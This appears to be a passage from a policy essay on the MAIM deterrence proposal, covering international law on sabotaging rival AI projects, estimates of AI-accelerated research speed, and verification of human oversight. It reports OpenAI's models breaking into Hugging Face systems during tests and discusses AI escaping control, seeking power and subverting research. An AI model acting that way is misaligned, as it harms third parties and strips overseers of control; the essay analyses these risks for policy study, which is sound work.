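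Official Chinese statements express more alarm about loss of control than about an American monopoly. In a safety framework published in September 2024, a national standards committee warned that AI might one day replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from people. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Beijing's public complaints about American AI policy have mostly concerned chip restrictions, and the government has not announced that a company's plan for recursive self-improvement would justify sabotage.

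There is more than one way to interpret this. The National Institute for Public Policy suspects that China wants to slow everyone else down while it catches up. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, gives a less cynical explanation in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They don't see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. Delaney likewise thinks the Chinese establishment may find it hard to take speculation about decisive AI advantages seriously, though he expects its awareness to grow.

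If these descriptions are accurate, China's government is currently less alarmed by American companies than MAIM predicts. That could change quickly. A government that says little about superintelligence in public may be studying it in private, so its silence is poor evidence of what it would tolerate.

### An act of war, or a threat of one

MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND, called the threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that an attempt to gain total dominance is itself coercive and can be considered an act of war, while a threat to interrupt it preserves a balance of power. They consider the threat proportionate because superintelligence could disable the other side's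 nuclear deterrent.

Current law gives this argument little support. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, but few would treat a research project that might produce a weapon in a year or two as one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. That reactor belonged to a government, so a strike on a private datacenter would be even harder to defend.

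Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison fairly describes what powerful states do, but Iran had signed a treaty limiting its nuclear work, and no such treaty exists for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predict that norms will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but a state that acted before the norms had changed would be asking others to accept a rule that did not exist when the target began its work.

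The legal objection is weaker against espionage and covert sabotage, which are low on the escalation ladder. International law hardly regulates espionage, and a covert operation that corrupted one training run might not count as a use of force. The operation could still be unlawful, but the saboteur could argue that its response was moderate without having to prove self-defence against an armed attack.

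Mazarr also argues that the threat isn't credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His argument is persuasive about destroying a national AI industry, but less so about delaying a single company's project, which is the kind of sabotage MAIM mostly relies on.

He also rejects the idea of a sudden bid. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, and thinks that many of its benefits will take years to turn into real power. If he is right, self-defence may never become urgent. But it might if an intelligence recursion could open a gap of several years in a few months, because a state that waited for an ordinary armed attack could lose the ability to respond.

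Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, rather than threaten each other, and to protect their AI systems well enough that an attack would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

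The two sides would therefore read the same government action in opposite ways. Suppose the US military began guarding OpenAI's datacenters and helping to disperse them. Mazarr would hope that this calmed both countries by removing the temptation to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that fortifies its projects and dismisses demands for transparency amply confirms its belligerent intentions. A rival that agreed with them would also see the guards as proof that the project was no longer private.

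The self-defence argument has a gap when applied to companies. Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotage on the grounds that a rival is "bidding for complete power", but the activity they most want to deter is an intelligence recursion, which a company could start to reduce its research costs without any state bidding for power. The justification would then have to come from the other half of the theory, the risk that the company might lose control.

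### Whether ownership matters if control is lost

Hendrycks and Khoja write that even a state's allies would have reason to be gravely concerned if it began a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. A rival state that feared a loss of control at OpenAI would not need to prove that the US government was behind the project.

In OpenAI's July 2026 accident, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's models and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to Nolan. If the models had broken into a Chinese hospital or power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide how to respond to what looked like an American cyberattack before anyone in America knew what had happened. The legal difference between a company's mistake and a government's operation would not have helped them much at that stage.

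Even if a company isn't treated as part of the state, a government can be legally responsible for failing to prevent the harm it causes. In the 1930s, fumes from a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. An AI that escaped from a private laboratory might lead to a similar claim, but the case would be harder. The tribunal dealt with damage that had already occurred, and nobody could usefully compensate the victims of a disaster on the scale that MAIM is meant to prevent.

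But ownership can still affect what a rival may do. If a private company is creating the danger, its government may be able to stop it, so the rival can ask that government to intervene. The June controls showed that Washington can withdraw a model in an afternoon. If the government is running the project itself, a request to stop is less likely to succeed, because the people receiving it have already decided to take the risk. A rival worried about a company's project therefore has a better alternative to sabotage than one worried about a state project.

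This matters for a plea of necessity, which fits the fear of losing control better than self-defence does. Under Article 25 of the Centre for International Law's text, a state may plead necessity only if breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and if doing so did not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. The plea cannot excuse aggression, so a missile strike would be very hard to justify this way. Covert interference with one training run would be easier to justify.

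Imminence would again be a problem. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could be imminent, but only if it was certain and inevitable. Even researchers who are very worried about losing control of AI usually express the risk as a probability.

A state also cannot rely on the plea if it contributed to the danger. China could hardly argue that American self-improvement research threatened everyone's survival while it allowed Alibaba to run similar experiments with fewer chips. The United States would have the same difficulty if it objected to Chinese research while allowing its own companies to do similar work. Either government would have a stronger case if it had first restrained its own companies and asked the other to do the same.

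## Whether a rival could tell when the line is crossed

MAIM's line depends on whether people or AI systems do the research, but much of what a rival fears depends on how fast the research goes. A laboratory's research could become dangerously fast while people still made some of the decisions. A laboratory could also hand every decision to its AI systems and gain little speed because it had too few chips to run their experiments. A foreign intelligence agency would have to estimate both autonomy and speed, which even the companies have trouble measuring.

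### Dangerous speed without full autonomy

Amdahl's law, which sets the upper limit on speed in Anthropic's second future, also covers cases where AI does its share quickly but not instantly. Let p be the share of the work that AI takes over, counted by the time people used to spend on it, and let s be the number of times faster that AI does it. Then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the share of its original time that a project now takes. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people did. A 100-day project then takes 20 days of human work and 8 days of AI work, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly, the project takes about ten days. That matches MAIM's tenfold speedup without crossing its line, provided the 10% left to people is directing the research.

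Small changes in the human share matter more as the share gets smaller. An outsider would struggle to tell whether people did 10% of a laboratory's research or 5%, but the maximum speedup is tenfold in the first case and twentyfold in the second. METR (2026) complained in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

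Limited computing power lowers these figures. Suppose that in the original 100 days people spent 10 on decisions and 20 waiting for experiments, and AI now does the other 70 days' work instantly. The project then takes 30 days, so it goes 3.3 times as fast instead of 10 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for this in a different way. She treats researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments as equally important, so making researchers four times as fast, with the same chips, only doubles the rate at which they find better algorithms. AI progress also comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers do not make those grow more quickly. She estimates that doubling the overall rate of progress would at first require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps about ten times as fast once they had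 used up the easier ideas.

On these assumptions, MAIM's tenfold speedup is much harder to reach than Amdahl's law alone implies. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they would have to arrive 19 times as fast to make overall progress ten times as fast. Researchers would then have to work about 360 times as fast, which is impossible under Amdahl's law unless people do less than 0.3% of the work. A laboratory could therefore double its speed while people made many of the decisions, but it would have to come very close to an intelligence recursion to reach a tenfold speedup.

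Nobody knows whether labour and computing power matter equally, and some bottlenecks may be less strict than they look. Thomas Kwa, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, considered a case in which coding was half the work and the other half was a strict bottleneck. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, so either other parts of their work have also sped up or much of the extra code is worth little.

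### How much judgement is left to people

People have kept decisions that require research taste to themselves for longer than coding, but AI is getting better at some of these decisions too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. They gave each model a research problem and a way of scoring solutions. The model described the experiments it wanted. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, then wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. The model used these to plan its next experiment, and the process repeated until it had used 40 hours of the chip's time.

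Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading laboratories, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions. At least two people tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it typically needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. This estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The trend is clearer, with the best models' efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

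The quality of the models' final solutions improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's standard, but their progress beyond it has been steadier. They also seem worse than experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

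The tasks had quick, reliable scores, which much frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though a drop that size could be chance with so few tasks. They also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

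TasteVal does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from guessing to the human rate.

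These results suggest that AI will take over choosing experiments before it takes over choosing problems. Better-chosen experiments also make computing power less of a limit. In the 100-day example, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would cut the wait for experiments from 20 days to about 9, and the project would go more than five times as fast. People would still spend ten days choosing problems and judging results, and a rival would see no new chips.

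### The forecast for 2027

Some forecasters expect AI to be able to take over the remaining human work very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. A company has reached this level when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had put the chance that it would arrive before 2029 at only 50%.

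The main reason for the change was METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the estimate, examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. METR tracked a combined score from many tests, most of which had clear answers. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, roughly 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

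Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They then extended several trends to estimate when each would reach the threshold. The trend in research taste would reach it in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty, and one based on staff estimates of their own productivity would reach it in mid-2028. When they fed the 1.7 figure into their full model of AI progress, the median date was February 2027.

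The forecasts agree fairly well, but most of them rest on about a year of data from one company, so they are not independent. Lorica notes that the central figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. However, METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year.

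Even with a perfect forecast of this threshold, a rival would not know when anyone will cross MAIM's line. A company that would rather have AI researchers than human ones may keep both, and may leave the people in charge. The rival would still have reason to prepare, because after the threshold the company could start a recursion by changing its procedures, without inventing anything.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

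METR had far better access than a foreign government could openly obtain, and it still could not determine how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is reasonable commercially and, for anyone worried about an arms race, on safety grounds too. But it means that the best evidence about automated research may also help other developers automate their own.

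A rival that stole the full version would still be in doubt, and would have nobody to ask about it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain what to make of it.

Even a numerical threshold has produced conflicting assessments. Anthropic's safety policy describes a point at which AI has made overall progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August 2026 the company published a document saying that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

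METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. MAIM's line isn't defined by a number, so a foreign government could even more easily misjudge whether it had been crossed.

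### Why researchers expect more secrecy

Rivals may find the systems harder to observe as they improve. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep the models that were best at AI research for themselves. The share is lower in the detailed results, where half of the 20 people who addressed the question clearly expected this, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

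The most common reason for not selling was competition, since a company that sold its best AI researcher would help its rivals catch up. Ten people also mentioned computing power, because chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, a company would lose money by selling that computing power for less than $1 million.

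Others thought that companies would have to sell their best models to satisfy investors, or that employees would leak the news. But a company could sell a weaker version and keep the original for its own research. A rival could then test the public model thoroughly and still learn little about the original.

The interviewees were divided over red lines. Several saw a conflict between making a line precise and making it meaningful. A rule based on a test score is easy to check, but the test may flag a model that isn't dangerous or miss one that is. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but much harder to measure. Many of those who disliked red lines preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they had automated. One interviewee worried that a line could be drawn too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be of use.

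The sample is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% agreed. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who had thought a lot about an intelligence explosion were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing one. The interviews also took place before OpenAI announced its timetable and before agents could do most of what they did in 2026.

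### The observability objection

Jason Ross Arnold argued in an AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem that states cannot see one another's AI progress well, and that a sudden jump in capability could take them by surprise. With such poor visibility, a rival may miss a recursion or attack a laboratory that has not started one.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a given laboratory has begun a recursion, and that a rival's analysts would recognise a real one 90% of the time but mistake assisted research for a recursion 10% of the time. In 1,000 assessments they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the event is rare and the signs are ambiguous.

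Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for transparency and verification would reduce the danger. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not make any laboratory easier to monitor. But a state that expects to keep its recursion hidden has little reason to fear sabotage, so poor visibility also weakens deterrence.

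Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja think similar ambiguity could work for AI, with continuing talks to make each side's limits clearer.

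One weakness in the comparison is that both countries know when a power grid fails, even if they argue about who was responsible, while satellites can't detect when a laboratory's staff stop reading their agents' proposals before approving them. An ambiguous threat may still make a company's leaders more cautious, particularly if they don't know how close they are to provoking a response, but it gives the rival's leaders little help in deciding whether to act.

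Other critics, Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis, questioned whether governments would understand the importance of what they observed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on important foreign technology, and that military hackers prepare attacks on it without needing a theory of superintelligence. This is a convincing argument that governments would collect the information, but a less convincing one that they would act on it. An agency could collect many reports on automated research while the country's leaders see AI mainly as a way to modernise factories. A professor from China who took part in the interviews said people there tended to think an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away.

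Chinese officials could encounter the opposite view without spies. On 12 November 2026, the portal ifeng (凤凰网) published *前OpenAI研究员改口*, a Chinese-language article about METR's figures and the new forecast for 2027. It appeared two days after the forecast and a week after METR's assessment, and said that the public version of the assessment left out the evidence on computing power.

### How much time a rival would have

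Abecassis argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, so a rival would discover that the line had been crossed too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most projections, superintelligence comes months to years after a recursion starts, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage.

A rival that takes a few months to respond to a recursion may fall well behind even if it then sabotages the project successfully. Suppose the rival needs three months to notice the recursion, persuade those in charge that it is real and decide what to do. If the recursion makes progress ten times as fast, the leader gains two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. Suppose the rival's sabotage then stops the project completely for six months, the shortest delay in Delaney's estimate. By the end of the delay, the rival has made nine months of progress since the recursion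 began and the leader has made thirty, so the leader's advantage has grown by 21 months. Without the sabotage, the leader would have made another five years of ordinary progress in those six months.

How careful a rival can be depends on the speedup. At twice the ordinary pace, the same three months would produce six months of progress, and a rival would have time to be careful. At ten times the pace, it would have a strong incentive to strike before checking whether the line had been crossed. Recent estimates slightly support Hendrycks and Khoja over Abecassis on how long a recursion would take. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

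Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that states could commit to earlier red lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. The obvious candidate is a limit on speed, such as Anthropic's threshold of twice the historical rate. A speed limit would give more warning, but it would abandon the distinction between assisted and autonomous research that makes MAIM tolerable to ordinary businesses. If METR's central estimate is right, at least one American company has about reached such a limit while people still direct its work.

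### Whether the lead would be decisive

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage. If a few months' lead in AI cannot be turned into domination, a rival government can wait for better evidence that the line has been crossed. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument relies on the recursion turning a small lead into a large one.

A lead can grow before that. If AI assistance made only the leader's progress 1.7 times as fast, a six-month gap would widen to about 14 months over a year. In practice the follower would have AI assistance too, and it might steal the leader's methods. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A theft would support Wildeford and Delaney's view that the gap will stay small. It would also leave two countries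 able to start a recursion, which would not reassure a government that fears loss of control.

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else, but it lists preventive war among the dangers of racing. A state has a motive to attack if it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if it is wrong. Wildeford and Delaney could therefore be right about the technology but wrong to expect restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

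### Whether published plans reassure or provoke

A rival can see little from outside, so it will naturally read what the companies publish. Hendrycks and Khoja did so when they claimed that most frontier AI companies were planning for a recursion. Their evidence was Amodei's remark about a durable lead and Altman's that progress would be very different if a decade of research took a year or a month. Both men were describing the effects of faster research, and neither said that AI would do the research without people.

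The claim looks more plausible now than it did in September 2025, since OpenAI, Alibaba and MiniMax have all described aims that could end in a recursion. But OpenAI's 2028 target still involves human supervision, and it would be more accurate to say that most of the leading companies are building what a recursion would need. A government that read Hendrycks and Khoja without checking the quotations could conclude that several companies had already announced that they intend to cross the line.

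Forecast dates are particularly likely to provoke early action, because sabotage takes time to prepare. If a government needs a year to get inside a company's network and expects trouble in March 2028, it has to begin by March 2027. If the forecast is 2027 instead, it has to begin at once. Even if the date turns out to be wrong, the government can use these preparations in any later crisis, and the company may discover them and treat them as an attack.

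Measurements can reassure a rival more than dates can, if they track whether people still run the research. OpenAI's finding that its agents contributed little to high-level planning is modest evidence that people do, and a rival can check later reports for any change. If companies published such findings regularly, a rival could also learn something when they stopped. One of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that a pattern of keeping the most advanced systems for internal use would itself suggest that a rapid takeoff was near.

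A rival will only be reassured by figures it believes, and companies have reasons to overstate how much of their research is automated, to impress investors, or to understate it, to keep regulators away. Anthropic's confident public statement in August and its more hesitant private one differed by only a few words, but a foreign agency that obtained both would be more suspicious of the next public statement. Independent assessors help, though METR worked with the consent of the company it assessed and had to accept that company's redactions.

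A roadmap on its own probably makes early sabotage more likely, because a rival can learn from it when to worry but not when there is no need to. Figures that an outsider could check would make early sabotage less likely, by giving a nervous government a reason to wait.

### What verification would have to measure

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could verify the location of AI chips and use AI to help inspect datacenters. These checks could show how much computing power a project has and might reveal a hidden one, but they would not show whether a project had crossed the line, because the same chips would use about as much electricity whether a person or an AI agent had chosen the experiment.

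*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that come closer. Some track the scale of automation, including the number of human researchers, the share of research spending that goes on computing rather than people, and how a company divides its computing power between uses. Outsiders can estimate a few of these from public information. A laboratory whose staff shrank while its spending on experiments rose sharply would deserve attention, but it might only have automated its programming.

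The measures most relevant to autonomy are harder to see from outside. They include how researchers spend their time, what agents have permission to do, and how far a company uses AI for high-stakes decisions. A permission list might show that an agent can start a small experiment by itself but needs a person's approval to begin a large training run. Chan and colleagues also want companies to count the AI errors that human reviewers missed in past work, and to record cases where AI systems subverted the research process.

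For MAIM, an inspector would have to go further and find out whether human approval was more than a formality. The inspector could sample important decisions, such as the choice of a model's design, and ask who proposed each one, how long a person spent on it, and how often people rejected the AI's recommendation. A low rejection rate might mean that staff had stopped paying attention or that the AI's recommendations had become very good. Asking the people who approved the decisions to explain them would help the inspector tell which.

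The speed of a laboratory's progress has to be measured separately, because a laboratory could pass every test of human control and still be increasing its lead over the rest of the world. METR's work suggests that measuring speed would require access to unreleased models and records of computing power over a year or more, and would still give only a range.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets and help a government oversee its own companies, but a rival would learn little from it. The totals can look safe while one laboratory is close to a recursion, and China and the United States would have no particular reason to trust each other's totals.

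A treaty might instead let inspectors from both countries, or from a body that both accepted, see the full records and report only whether a laboratory had stayed within agreed limits. The inspectors would still learn the methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Each government would have to choose between letting a few foreign inspectors see how its companies automate research and leaving its rival unsure whether those companies had stayed within the limits.
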